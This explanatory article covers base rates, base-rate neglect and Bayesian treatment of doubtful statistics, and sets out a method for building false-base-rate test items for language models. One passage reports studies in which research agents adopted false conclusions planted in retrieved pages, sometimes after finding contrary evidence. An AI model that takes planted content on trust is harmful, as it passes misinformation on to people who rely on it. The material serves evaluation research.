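# False base rates as a test of how language models update on evidence

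## Base rates, updating and what a false base rate is

A base rate is the share of a population that has some property, such as the proportion of adults who carry a disease or of loans that end in default. Judging a single case soundly requires combining the base rate with evidence about that case, and Bayes' rule specifies how to do this. A false-base-rate scenario uses this rule to test language models. The experimenter gives the model a wrong base rate and evidence about one case, then asks for a probability. How closely the answer follows the wrong base rate indicates how much the model relies on a statistic in the prompt relative to what it learned in training.

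No established benchmark has this name. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related experiments. Psychologists have studied how people use base rates they have no reason to doubt, and more recent work has examined what models do with false material in their sources.

### One disease and one test

Suppose 1% of the women in a population have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of the women who have it (the test's sensitivity) and for 9% of the women who do not (its false-positive rate). One woman, about whom we know nothing else, tests positive. How likely is she to have the disease?

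Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, use these figures for mammography and show that the easiest way to find the answer is to count people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, about 89 also test positive. So 98 women test positive and 9 of them are ill, which means a woman who tests positive has a 9.2% chance of having the disease. The chance is low even though the test is reasonably good, because there are so many more healthy women that the small share of them who test positive outnumber the ill women who do.

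The positive result is the case evidence, meaning information about the single case. The 9.2% is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis (here, that the woman is ill) once one has taken the evidence into account. Everything that the evidence contributes fits into one number, the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here that is 90% divided by 9%, or 10. If one writes probabilities as odds, Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

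posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the base rate in another notation. A prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10 out of 109, again 9.2%.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, negative for lower probabilities and positive for higher ones. The woman's log-odds start at −4.60, and the positive test adds 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), which brings them to −2.29 after rounding.

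Suppose her doctor now reads a report that wrongly puts the prevalence at 30%. Nothing about the woman or the test has changed, but a doctor who believes the figure and reasons correctly from it will reach a very different estimate of the probability that she has the disease.

| | True prevalence, 1% | False prevalence, 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill women among 1,000 | 10 | 300 |
| Ill women who test positive | 9 | 270 |
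| Healthy women who test positive | 89 | 63 |
| Prior odds | 1 to 99 | 3 to 7 |
| Posterior odds | 10 to 99 | 30 to 7 |
| Posterior | 9.2% | 81.1% |
| Log-odds before the test | −4.60 | −0.85 |
| Log-odds after the test | −2.29 | 1.46 |

The false figure makes a positive result that is probably a false alarm look like a probable illness. The apparent size of this error depends on the scale. In percentage points, the two prevalences are 29 apart before the test, and the posteriors are 72 apart after a positive result but only about 4 apart after a negative one (0.1% and 4.5%). In log-odds, the gap is 3.75 in all three cases, because a test result shifts both log-odds by the same amount. A reader who trusts the false figure completely will therefore seem badly misled after a positive result and hardly misled after a negative one if the error is measured only in percentage points.

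### Base-rate neglect

Even when the base rate is beyond dispute, people often give it less weight than Bayes' rule requires, and sometimes they ignore it entirely. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

Kahneman and Tversky started research on this subject with an experiment in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and had written a short description of each. They told another 86 people the same story, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how probable it was that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles.

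The design works even though nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a fondness for carpentry. Whatever ratio a participant assumes multiplies the prior odds equally in both groups, so it cancels when one compares them. For every description, the odds that the person is an engineer should be (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or about 5.4, times as high in the engineer-heavy group as in the other. The average answers were 55% in the engineer-heavy group and 50% in the other. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) converts these into an odds ratio of about 1.2.

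The same participants used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. Asked about a man they knew nothing about, they answered 70% in one group and 30% in the other. Kahneman and Tversky also gave them a description of a man called Dick, written to carry no information about his profession. The median answer was then 50% in both groups, so even worthless evidence displaced the base rate. Any test of updating should allow for this, because a reader who can repeat a prevalence correctly may still drop it when given evidence about the case.

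Medical training does not remove the problem. In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School about a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease (question reproduced in Cosmides and Tooby, 1996). Among 1,000 people there will be one true case and about 50 false positives, so the answer is roughly 2%. Only 18% gave that answer, while 45% answered 95%.

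The size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is presented. When Cosmides and Tooby gave the Harvard question to 25 Stanford students in its original wording, 12% gave the correct answer, 2%. In another group of 25, 56% answered correctly when the question gave the same facts as counts of people and asked for a count. The rewording also made several other changes, such as stating the sensitivity, which the original omits, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the counts. A later meta-analysis of 35 studies, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*, found a smaller gain, from about 4% correct answers to about 24%.

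"Neglect" is also too strong a word for the typical case. Benjamin and colleagues describe the bias as if a person multiplied the prior log-odds by a number, α, before adding the evidence. An α of 1 is Bayes' rule and an α of 0 is complete neglect. They cite a pooled estimate of 0.61 from 14 papers in which people judged draws from urns and similar devices. In the disease example, someone with that α who gave the test result its full weight would answer 38% instead of 9.2%. But such an average may describe few people. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of problems than the usual rare disease with an accurate test, and found that participants fell into two clusters, those who ignored the base rate almost entirely and those who used it almost in full.

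### When the figure itself is in doubt

In all these problems the base rate is a stipulation, a figure the reader is meant to assume. The problems test only whether the reader uses that figure. There is no outside fact about how many engineers the psychologists interviewed, so someone who objected that 70 seemed high would have misunderstood the exercise.

A false-base-rate scenario instead makes a false assertion about a real population. A language model's training data usually contains other figures for the same population, so the scenario sets two base rates against each other. The stated base rate is the figure that the prompt gives, whether true or false. The model's own base rate is the figure that it gives when the prompt states none. Kahneman and Tversky studied both kinds in people, but separately. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, participants were given a figure about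 which they could have no opinion of their own. In another experiment, participants read about a graduate student called Tom W. and ranked his likely fields of study without being given any figures, so any base rate had to come from their own knowledge. They ignored that base rate too. Over 95% thought computer science likelier than the humanities or education, although a separate group's estimates put the prior odds at about 3 to 1 the other way.

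Giving the stated figure less than its full weight is a mistake in the Harvard problem, but it may be good judgement if the figure is false. A sound reader would then discount the figure according to how reliable the source seems. In one version of Cosmides and Tooby's experiment, four of the 25 students gave answers that were neither the correct 2% nor the bare base rate. Two of these four had reasoned correctly, but from a prevalence of 1 in 100 or 5 in 1,000 instead of the stated 1 in 1,000. Misreading would explain this as well as doubt would. Either way, a marking scheme that accepts only the official answer counts sound updating from a different base rate as a failure to update.

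Neglecting a base rate and doubting it can look alike, since both weaken the stated figure's influence on the answer. A reader who neglects base rates altogether uses only the test result, and a likelihood ratio of 10 applied to even odds gives 91%. A reader who disbelieves the report uses their own base rate instead and, if it is accurate, answers 9.2%. If the report gives a false prevalence of 30%, the face-value answer is 81.1%. Neglect raises the answer from there and doubt lowers it, so the experimenter can tell them apart. If the report gives 0.1%, the face-value answer is about 1%, and neglect and doubt both raise it, so the direction of the change no longer distinguishes them.

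### Three ways in which a base rate can mislead

In the simplest case, the number is wrong, as when the report states that 30% of women have the disease but the best available figure is 1%. This is a false base rate in the strict sense, meaning a stated base rate that differs from the best available figure for the population named. The sentence may be well formed and the study behind it possible, so only someone who knows something about the disease, or looks it up, can tell that the figure is wrong.

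A number can also be impossible given the study described. Suppose the report bases its prevalence on a survey of 40 women and gives the result as 1.3%. No such survey could have produced that figure, since one woman in 40 is 2.5% and none is zero. Spotting this takes arithmetic but no medical knowledge. An impossible figure can still be close to the truth, as 1.3% is here, but its impossibility makes the report less reliable as evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, call such figures structurally impossible, and they planted several in the messages they gave models to read.

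A base rate can also be correct but belong to a different population. Suppose 30% of the women whom doctors refer to a specialist clinic have the disease. Applying that figure to a woman who came for routine screening gives the same 81.1% as a false base rate of 30% would. To catch the error, the reader has to compare the patient with the population that was counted. Cosmides and Tooby make this point about the Harvard problem, where 2% is correct only if the population's base rate is the appropriate prior and the person tested was drawn at random from that population. Someone who assumes that doctors mostly test people with symptoms has grounds for a higher answer. If the report names the clinic, the 30% is true and the error is in applying it to the wrong patient, but if the report attributes the 30% to women in general, the base rate is false. For a woman who is a patient at the clinic,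 30% is the right starting point, so it would also be a mistake to distrust every surprising figure.

### Why the question arises for language models

People increasingly use language models to read for them. Pradhan and Goley describe the models as intermediaries that summarise conflicting evidence and inform decisions in fields from medicine to finance. The documents these models process contain wrong figures, some included by mistake and some deliberately, and a wrong prevalence affects every individual judgement based on it.

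Several experiments from 2026 suggest that models are easily misled by what they retrieve. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed a single plausible but false article at the top of the search results in a miniature artificial internet. The accuracy of six frontier models collapsed, and they did little further searching, although they had unrestricted access to truthful pages. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which are systems that search, read and write up their findings with little supervision. These agents often adopted a planted false conclusion on tasks they had solved before, sometimes after retrieving decisive evidence against it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) generated 5,933 misleading documents for such agents and found that defences applied before or after the research reduced but did not eliminate the adoption of false conclusions.

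These results apply to base rates only by analogy, because they concern whole conclusions, which an agent either adopts or does not, and may adopt for many reasons besides trust in a number. A base rate allows a finer measurement, because Bayes' rule gives the exact answer a model should give if it fully accepts the false figure. In the disease example, a model whose own base rate is 1% should answer 81.1% if it accepts the report entirely and 9.2% if it ignores it. An answer of 40% is almost exactly half-way between the two in log-odds.

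## What a sound reasoner does with a base rate that may be false

Whether 40% is a good answer in the disease example depends on how credible the report is, which a sound reader has to judge before applying Bayes' rule. *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* criticises researchers for skipping this step and assuming that the base rate they print is the participant's prior. A person's prior is their probability given everything they know before the new evidence arrives, including what they already believed about the disease and how much they trust the source.

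### Blending the two base rates

Let r be the reader's credence, or degree of belief, that the stated figure is accurate, once they have read it. If the figure is accurate, the woman's chance of being ill before the test is 30%. If it is not, the reader has learned nothing from it and falls back on their own figure of 1%. Her overall chance before the test is the average of the two, weighted by credence:

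effective base rate = r × stated base rate + (1 − r) × own base rate

A reader who thinks the report as likely to be right as wrong has an r of 0.5 and an effective base rate of 15.5%, or odds of 15.5 to 84.5. The positive test multiplies these odds by 10, giving 155 to 84.5, or a probability of 64.7%. This posterior is the reference answer against which an experimenter should score that reader's reply.

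Counting people gives the same result. Imagine 1,000 women from a population in which 30% have the disease and 1,000 from one in which 1% do, with no way to tell which population the patient comes from. In the first group, 270 ill and 63 healthy women test positive, and in the second, 9 ill and 89 healthy women do. Of the 431 women who test positive, 279 (64.7%) are ill.

A positive result is evidence about the base rate, because positive results are 3.4 times as common where 30% of women are ill as where 1% are. Of the 431 women who test positive, 333 come from the high-prevalence population, so a reader's credence in the 30% figure should rise from 50% to 77%. A negative result should lower it to 43%. After a positive result, the probability of illness is 81.1% if the base rate is 30% and 9.2% if it is 1%. Weighting these posteriors by 77% and 23% gives the correct 64.7%, apart from rounding.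 A simple average gives 45.1%, almost 20 percentage points too low, because it leaves the reader's credence at 50% after the test has come back.

For a single patient, the reader can ignore all this and apply Bayes' rule to the effective base rate. Two readers with the same effective rate should give the same answer, even if one is certain of it and the other is unsure whether the true rate is very high or very low. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, tested whether people behave this way. Participants saw a grid of 100 black and white squares, first for a quarter of a second and in later rounds for up to 30 seconds. They then judged the colour of a randomly chosen square with the help of a test that was right 60% or 80% of the time. After longer looks, they were more confident about the proportion of white squares and gave it more weight and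 the test less, although this confidence should make no difference. All participants did the brief rounds first, so practice may explain part of the change.

The shortcut fails when a scenario asks about several patients from the same population. After one woman tests positive, a reader who began at r = 0.5 gives the 30% figure a credence of 77%. The effective base rate for the next woman is then 23.4%, and if she also tests positive, the right answer for her is 75.3%. An experimenter who put several cases in one conversation and scored them all against 64.7% would mark correct answers as wrong.

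The table gives the reference answer for other values of r. The last column shows the weight on the stated base rate. This weight is the answer's position, in log-odds, on a scale from 0 (the answer implied by the reader's own base rate) to 1 (the answer implied by the stated base rate).

| Credence in the figure (r) | Effective base rate | Posterior after a positive test | Weight on the stated figure |
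|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.2% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2.45% | 20.1% | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 5.35% | 36.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 64.7% | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 27.1% | 78.8% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 30% | 81.1% | 1 |

An answer of 40%, half-way in log-odds, corresponds to a credence of about 18% in the stated figure. The weight exceeds the credence because 30% is so much larger than 1% that even a small share of it dominates the average. When the false figure is too low, the weight is smaller than the credence. A reader whose own base rate is 30% and who half believes a report of 1% also arrives at a base rate of 15.5%, but the weight on the stated figure is then only 0.23. The same sound reader will therefore seem to trust inflated statistics too much and deflated ones too little.

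### Surprise as evidence against the source

So far r has been a given. In practice it depends on the source and on the figure itself, because a surprising claim is a reason to doubt whoever makes it. Let ρ be the source reliability, the probability that the source reports the true figure. Bayes' rule then gives the credence:

r = ρ × P(figure is true) / [ρ × P(figure is true) + (1 − ρ) × P(an unreliable source gives this figure)]

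Here P(figure is true) is the probability that the reader gave to a prevalence of 30% before seeing the report. Suppose this was 1 in 1,000 and the source is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that when the source is wrong, it gives 30% one time in 20, as it would if it picked at random among 20 round numbers. In 10,000 reports, the reader should expect 9 that correctly give a prevalence of 30% and 50 that give it wrongly. The reader's credence in the 30% figure should therefore be 9/59, or about 0.15.

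The same reasoning applies to an imperfect test for a rare disease. The source is good, but the reader considers a true prevalence of 30% so improbable that they should expect more false reports of it than correct ones. A source would have to be right about 98% of the time before the reader should give this report even odds of being right.

With r at 0.15, the effective base rate is about 5.4% and the posterior is 36%. A reader who is 85% sure that the report is wrong should still give an answer about four times as high as the 9.2% they would have given without it. An answer of 36% therefore doesn't prove that the reader was fooled, because even a small chance of a high base rate can raise the posterior substantially.

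The same formula can justify almost fully accepting or almost fully rejecting the stated base rate, depending on what the reader knew beforehand. Someone who knows nothing about the disease might think that 30% is as likely to be the true prevalence as it is to be an unreliable source's guess. The figure then gives no reason to doubt the source, so r stays at 0.9 and the answer is 78.8%. A specialist who put the chance of a 30% prevalence at 1 in 100,000 would have an r of about 0.002 and answer 9.6%. Both reason correctly from the same statement, so an experimenter cannot call either answer a mistake without some idea of what the reader believed and how reliable the source should have seemed.

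### What the calculation takes for granted

The least realistic assumption is that a report is either accurate or worthless. Many wrong statistics are still informative. An old survey may once have been accurate, and a campaigner who triples a true figure still reveals something about its size. A reader who concludes that a stated base rate is wrong in a way like these should still move their own part of the way towards it. The formula for r also leaves out the possibility that an unreliable source is right by chance, which is harmless here because the reader thinks 30% so improbable.

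A greater difficulty is that nobody knows how often an unreliable source would give a figure of 30%. If the chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 20, r would rise to 0.47, and the answer would go from 36% to 63%. An experimenter can narrow the plausible values by describing the source, but a reference answer that depends on such a guess should still come with a range.

The calculation also assumes that the woman is a random member of the population, that the test's accuracy doesn't depend on the prevalence, and that the reader trusts the accuracy stated in the prompt. The last assumption is awkward because in many scenarios the same document supplies both the prevalence and the accuracy, so a reader who doubts the prevalence has some reason to doubt the accuracy too.

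Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out how such doubt affects a Bayesian's updating. They start from a property of Bayes' rule that they call homogeneity, which means that the update depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis, not on their absolute size. If a positive result occurred in only 0.9% of ill women and 0.09% of healthy ones, its likelihood ratio would still be 10, and a reader who completely trusts the description of the test would learn as much from a positive result as before.

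Noor and Yang drop homogeneity, keep their other axioms of Bayesian updating, and prove that the reader must then behave like a Bayesian who replaces each stated likelihood with a blend:

likelihood used = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × fallback likelihood

The weight τ is the reader's trust in the description, and the fallback is what the reader expects if the description is wrong. The formula is the same as for the effective base rate, but applied to the test instead of the prevalence. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the reader expects a badly described test to come up positive half the time, whether or not the woman is ill. The stated 90% and 9% become 70% and 29.5%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.4. The stated 0.9% and 0.09% become 25.45% and about 25.05%, and the ratio falls to 1.02, so a positive result is almost no evidence of illness. This two-state example only illustrates the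 formula, because the proof requires at least four possible states of the world. Noor and Yang compare the effect to an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam.

Their result offers a way to tell distrust of the test from simple neglect of the base rate. Rules that multiply the prior log-odds by a fixed number, like the α of the previous section, preserve homogeneity. If an experimenter keeps the likelihood ratio at 10 but makes the positive result rarer, a reader who merely neglects base rates should therefore give the same answer as before, while one who distrusts the description should update less. Noor and Yang also warn against explaining away errors too easily, since almost any answer can look rational if an analyst may attribute any beliefs to the reader. In the disease example, each answer between 9.2% and 81.1%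 can be justified by some value of r, so distrust explains an answer only if independent evidence supports that value. Doubt about the prevalence alone cannot account for an answer of 91%, which lies outside this range.

### Judging a source by its claims

The treatment of unreliable sources above follows *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), in which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled an unreliable witness as a randomiser, someone equally likely to make a given report whether or not it is true. A randomiser's report therefore gives no evidence about whether it is true, and an improbable report makes it more likely that the witness is a randomiser.

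von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways of learning how reliable a source is. The outcome-based way is to compare its claims with what turns out to be true, as one does when checking pregnancy tests against later births. The belief-based way is to compare its claims with what one already believes. Someone who hears that the earth is flat should become slightly more inclined to believe it and considerably less inclined to trust the speaker. A reader who meets a strange prevalence in a single document can only use the belief-based way.

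People use a claim to judge its source without being prompted. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants revised their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim was.

Readers can go wrong by using an existing belief to judge the evidence against it, as a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, studied by von Sydow and his co-authors, shows. Suppose a reader is 90% confident of a claim and hears a source deny it, having expected the source to be right two times in three. By Olsson's equations, with the starting assumptions about trust that von Sydow and his co-authors use, confidence in the claim falls to 82% and the source's expected reliability falls from 67% to 55%. If the source repeats its denial with new evidence, confidence falls only to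 79%. It would have fallen to 69% if the reader's trust in the source had stayed fixed, so revising trust slows the correction if the claim is false.

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to measure the harm done by misjudging one's evidence. As von Sydow and colleagues summarise the results, simulated agents who revised their trust did about as well as agents who never revised it, and slightly worse when the evidence was right more often than wrong. Revising trust helped somewhat when the agents started with correct base rates, though errors remained large under many conditions.

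The 2019 simulations placed 50 agents in a network where they could share their opinions. Agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but in some runs they split into camps with opposite beliefs and stayed split. Olsson's model allows a source to be worse than chance, so an agent that distrusts a source enough treats its objections as evidence for the agent's own opinion. The agents became entrenched through the arithmetic of updating alone, without any wish to protect their opinions. This reversal is harder to produce with base rates because a prevalence has no single opposite, but the slower correction remains.

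In the disease example, suppose the report is right and the reader's 1% is wrong. The reader cannot see which figure is true, so their calculation is the same, and they arrive at 36% when the best answer is 81.1%. If they also conclude that the source is of the unreliable kind and keep that opinion, their credence in a second, unrelated figure that is just as surprising will be about 0.4%, even if that figure is also correct.

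Independent confirmation greatly raises credence in a doubtful base rate. If a second source, equally reliable and unconnected to the first, also gives 30%, credence in the figure rises from 15% to 97%, because two unreliable sources would rarely give the same number by chance. Two web pages that copied the figure from the same press release don't provide this confirmation.

### What people do with doubtful base rates

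In *Seeing is Believing*, Welsh and Navarro (2007) asked whether base-rate neglect might partly reflect reasonable distrust. They had 20 people imagine themselves on a survey team on an alien planet. In each scenario, participants learned the results of an earlier sample of 20 or 200 observations, which served as the base rate, and of a new sample of 4, 8 or 12. A given property appeared in 25% of the earlier sample and 75% of the new one, or the reverse, and participants estimated its true proportion. The earlier data were recent, local and collected by the participant in the high-trust version, and old, from elsewhere and collected by someone else in the low-trust version.

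The main analysis used the 14 participants whose estimates always lay between the two samples. On average they gave the new data too much weight in 23 of the 24 conditions, the usual base-rate neglect. But in all 12 comparisons they gave the base rate more weight when its source was trustworthy. Welsh and Navarro expressed trust as the number of new observations that one old observation is worth. With a trustworthy source, the estimated value was 0.94 for a base rate of 25% and 1.41 for one of 75%. With a doubtful source, the values were 0.25 and 0.23, so participants treated an old observation as worth about a quarter of a new one.

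If 20 earlier observations show a rate of 25% and 4 new ones show 75%, someone who counts every observation equally should estimate 33%, while someone who discounts each old observation to a quarter of a new one should estimate 47%. This simplifies Welsh and Navarro's calculation, which also allowed for the way people compress large sample sizes. A second experiment with the same participants tested the reasons for distrust separately. Participants gave data from a distant place about a third of full weight, and gave old data, or data someone else had collected, a little under two-thirds.

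These participants had no opinions about alien predators, so they had no background knowledge to weigh against the base rate. The experiment shows that descriptions of a source alone can change how much weight people give a figure, but it does not test what they do when the figure contradicts something they know. Each person also saw all the versions, which made the differences between sources hard to miss. Welsh and Navarro's journal article *Seeing is believing* (2012) again reports that people's use of base rates varies with how trustworthy the data behind them seem, and argues that neglecting base rates is often the right strategy. *Re-Examining Base-Rate Neglect* supports this with 2,052 participants, who read a story about an unfaithful partner and estimated the chance of further infidelity. The study changed the context of the base rate in three ways, and each change affected the estimates.

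Evans, Handley and colleagues (2002) reported five experiments in *Background beliefs in Bayesian inference*. Either the base rate or the diagnostic information could come from participants' own beliefs or from statistics the experimenters presented. Both kinds of information influenced the answers, but beliefs tended to dominate.

In *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate* (Rottman, 2016), the weight on the prior ranged from near 0 to 0.43 and the weight on the likelihood ratio from 0.19 to 1.97, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule requires. In an experiment where both quantities came from participants' own beliefs, the weights were 0.03 for the prior and 0.88 for the likelihood ratio. Participants therefore neglected the base rate even when it was their own belief, so a person who ignores a stated prevalence may not have replaced it with their own estimate.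 This evidence bears only indirectly on false base rates, because taking one quantity from beliefs and the other from statistics is different from presenting a statistic that contradicts a belief.

Experts do better with priors of their own. Rottman asked 214 physicians to estimate the chance of colorectal cancer in three patients, before and after various test results, and then to state how accurate they thought each test was. He could then compare each answer with the one implied by that physician's own beliefs, correct or not. The physicians used their priors much more than participants in earlier research had, but still less than Bayes' rule requires. Between 63% and 69% of their answers were higher than their own beliefs implied, even after negative results.

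## Building a scenario step by step

The parts of a false-base-rate item are easy to write individually but hard to fit together so that a given answer has only one likely explanation.

### From a real population to a false sentence

The designer starts with a property whose frequency researchers have measured well. Inherited red–green colour deficiency is a good candidate, because medical references broadly agree that it affects about 8% of men of northern European descent. The designer should record the figure's source, when the data were collected and which group it describes (the reference class), because all of these affect whether a statement is false. For example, 8% is correct for these men but about double the rate for adults in general, because colour deficiency is rare in women. If a rate changes over time, as unemployment does, the statement must also give the year.

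The next step is to ask the model under test for the rate in several separate conversations, to find out what it answers before it sees the false figure. A false rate of 27% conflicts with the estimate of a model that answers about 8%, but agrees with that of a model that already answers 27%. The designer therefore has to question the model before choosing the false value, and an item that works for one model may not work for another.

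The false value could be 27% or 2%, for example, though how far it should differ from the true value is a separate problem. These two are equally wrong in opposite directions, because the odds at 27% are about 4.3 times the odds at 8%, which are about 4.3 times the odds at 2%.

The scenario has to state the base rate as a fact, for example "A recent survey found that 27% of these men have the deficiency". Opening the sentence with "Suppose that" would make the figure a stipulation. Wording can affect how credible a claim is, so only the number in the sentence should change between versions.

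### Evidence of known strength

The simplest evidence about an individual case is a test with a stated accuracy. Suppose a three-second screen test flags 60% of men who have the deficiency and 6% of men who do not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. The designer invented this test, so the model's training data cannot contain a different figure for its accuracy. It also helps to attribute the base rate to a survey but state the test's accuracy as part of the problem, so that a model that distrusts the survey has less reason to distrust the test.

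The numbers should also be chosen so that common mistakes give answers that differ from the answers of interest and from each other. If the test flags a man, the probability that he has the deficiency is 46.5% at the true base rate, 78.7% if the base rate is 27% and 16.9% if it is 2%. A model that ignores the base rate will answer 91%, and one that repeats the test's sensitivity will answer 60%. In the disease example, these two mistakes give 91% and 90%, which are too close to tell apart.

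Descriptions of people are more natural than test results, but their strength as evidence is usually unknown. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models a set of psychology questions, including Kahneman and Tversky's description of Jack. As in the original experiment, the answers are informative only when compared between the engineer-heavy and lawyer-heavy versions. Bini and colleagues put both versions in one prompt and told the model to treat them separately. Two versions of a false-base-rate item can't share a prompt, because two different figures for one real population would reveal that at least one is wrong.

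A designer can also ask the model how strong it considers the evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), models read that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and estimated how likely each was to be the doctor. They then learned that the man (in other sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Finally, they estimated what percentage of doctors and what percentage of nurses of that sex perform surgery. These percentages and the first estimate together imply a posterior, which the experimenter can compare with the model's second estimate. The comparison checks whether the model is self-consistent, whatever the true percentages are. A false-base-rate item could combine a likelihood ratio elicited this way with the stated base rate instead of the model's own.

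### Measuring the strength of a stereotype

In *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues developed a way to measure the strength of many descriptions at once. They used short items that replace Jack's biography with a single adjective. For example, a study contains 995 politicians and 5 nurses, person L is kind, and the reader decides whether L is more likely to be a politician or a nurse.

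GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B rated from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives fits the typical member of each of 58 groups, mostly occupations. Each score is the average of 20 ratings. An item combines two groups with one adjective, and its strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' scores. If "nerdy" scores 80 for computer programmers and 10 for construction workers, the strength is ln 8, or 2.08. Combining every pair of groups with every adjective produced 109,098 items, which are available in the R package baserater. The GPT-4 ratings cost about $54, compared with an estimated $320 for human ratings of similar quality.

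The models' ratings were close to people's. Across 100 combinations of group and adjective, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 50 North Americans, and Llama's at 0.82. In a second experiment, 151 people solved 240 items each. Each extra unit of stereotype strength made the odds of choosing the group that the stereotype favoured about 3.5 times as high.

Beucler and colleagues also rated 88 items from an earlier study that were meant to involve uniformly strong stereotypes. The strengths ranged from 0.02 to 2.17, with a mean of 0.97. Read as likelihood ratios, these are 1.02, 8.8 and 2.6. In the weakest item, the choice is whether a helpful person is a consultant or an aerobics instructor, and the description gives almost no evidence either way. In the strongest, the choice is whether a loud person is a high school coach or a librarian. If a test set mixes such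 items without measuring their strength, a reader may seem to respect the base rate in one and neglect it in another only because the evidence differs in strength.

The database supplies case evidence for a false-base-rate item, but its base rates are stipulated for imaginary samples. A designer would have to replace them with the real shares of two occupations in some workforce. The ratings are also not quite likelihoods. A score of 80 does not mean that 80% of programmers are nerdy, and the prompt told the models to reproduce stereotypes, even unfounded ones. Beucler and colleagues also tried asking how many of 100 group members would have the trait, which is the quantity Bayes' rule needs. GPT-4's answers still correlated with the human ratings at 0.85. This wording is better for a false-base-rate item, and the model under test should give the ratings, since its associations may differ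 from those of GPT-4 or of the Americans and Canadians in the validation studies.

### The question, the answer format and the human check

The question should name the same population and property as the statistic, and it should ask for a number. If it only asks whether the man probably has the deficiency, the right answer is "no" at both the true rate of 8% and the false rate of 2%, so the answer would not show whether the false figure had any effect. In *Two base rates, two weights*, a theoretical paper on human judgement, Shavit (2026) argues more generally that the response format determines what a study can measure. For example, when people choose between two outcomes after seeing the same cue, their choices don't show how far they correct for how common the cue is, but a graded rating does.

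Fixed answer scales are convenient but lose information. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models. According to *Shachi* (2025), the models answer on a seven-point scale or an eleven-point percentage scale, and the order of the options is sometimes reversed in case a model favours certain positions. The three models tested in *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) picked the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, when chance would give 36.8%. An eleven-point scale is also too coarse near its ends. If the colour test does not flag the man, the right answer is 3.6% at the true base rate and 0.9% at the deflated one, and both round to zero. A free percentage with one decimal place avoids both problems.

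A few people should check the item before it is given to any model. One should look up the base rate without knowing which figure the designer thinks is true. Others, who know Bayes' rule, should solve each version, taking its figure as given. If they disagree about the answer, the wording is probably at fault. The Harvard problem would have failed this check because it leaves out the test's sensitivity. Checkers can also rate how surprising each figure is, though their ratings don't replace a measure of how unexpected it is to the model. A handful of raters is usually enough. In Beucler and colleagues' data, the average of four or five people's ratings correlated at about 0.63 with another person's, and adding more people raised this only to about 0.70.

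### What each control version rules out

A model's answer to the version with the false base rate means little by itself. Huang and colleagues present every test twice, with and without the feature that should trigger a bias, and measure the bias as the difference between the answers. Two versions are enough when that feature is irrelevant to the correct answer, but a base rate is relevant and may be true, so testing its effect takes more than two versions.

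A version of the scenario with no statistic shows how the model combines its own base rate with the test result. If the model answers 70% to this version and 75% to the false one, its answer shifts by only 5 percentage points, even though 75% is more than 28 points above the correct 46.5%.

A version with the true statistic shows how stating a correct base rate affects the answer. If a model's own estimate is already 8%, reading that the rate is 8% should not change its answer. If the answer changes anyway, the statistic may have prompted the model to calculate instead of guessing. A false statistic could prompt the same change, so the effect of the falsehood is the difference between the model's answers to the false and true versions.

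A version with an irrelevant number of the same size tests for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number the reader has just seen. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that overestimates a disease's prevalence after being asked whether it is more or less than 80%. In the colour-vision item, the irrelevant sentence could report that 27% of men changed their phone company last year. If this raises the answer as much as the false prevalence does, the rise is not evidence that the model accepted the prevalence. A figure about men who wear glasses might be unsuitable, because it could be relevant to colour vision.

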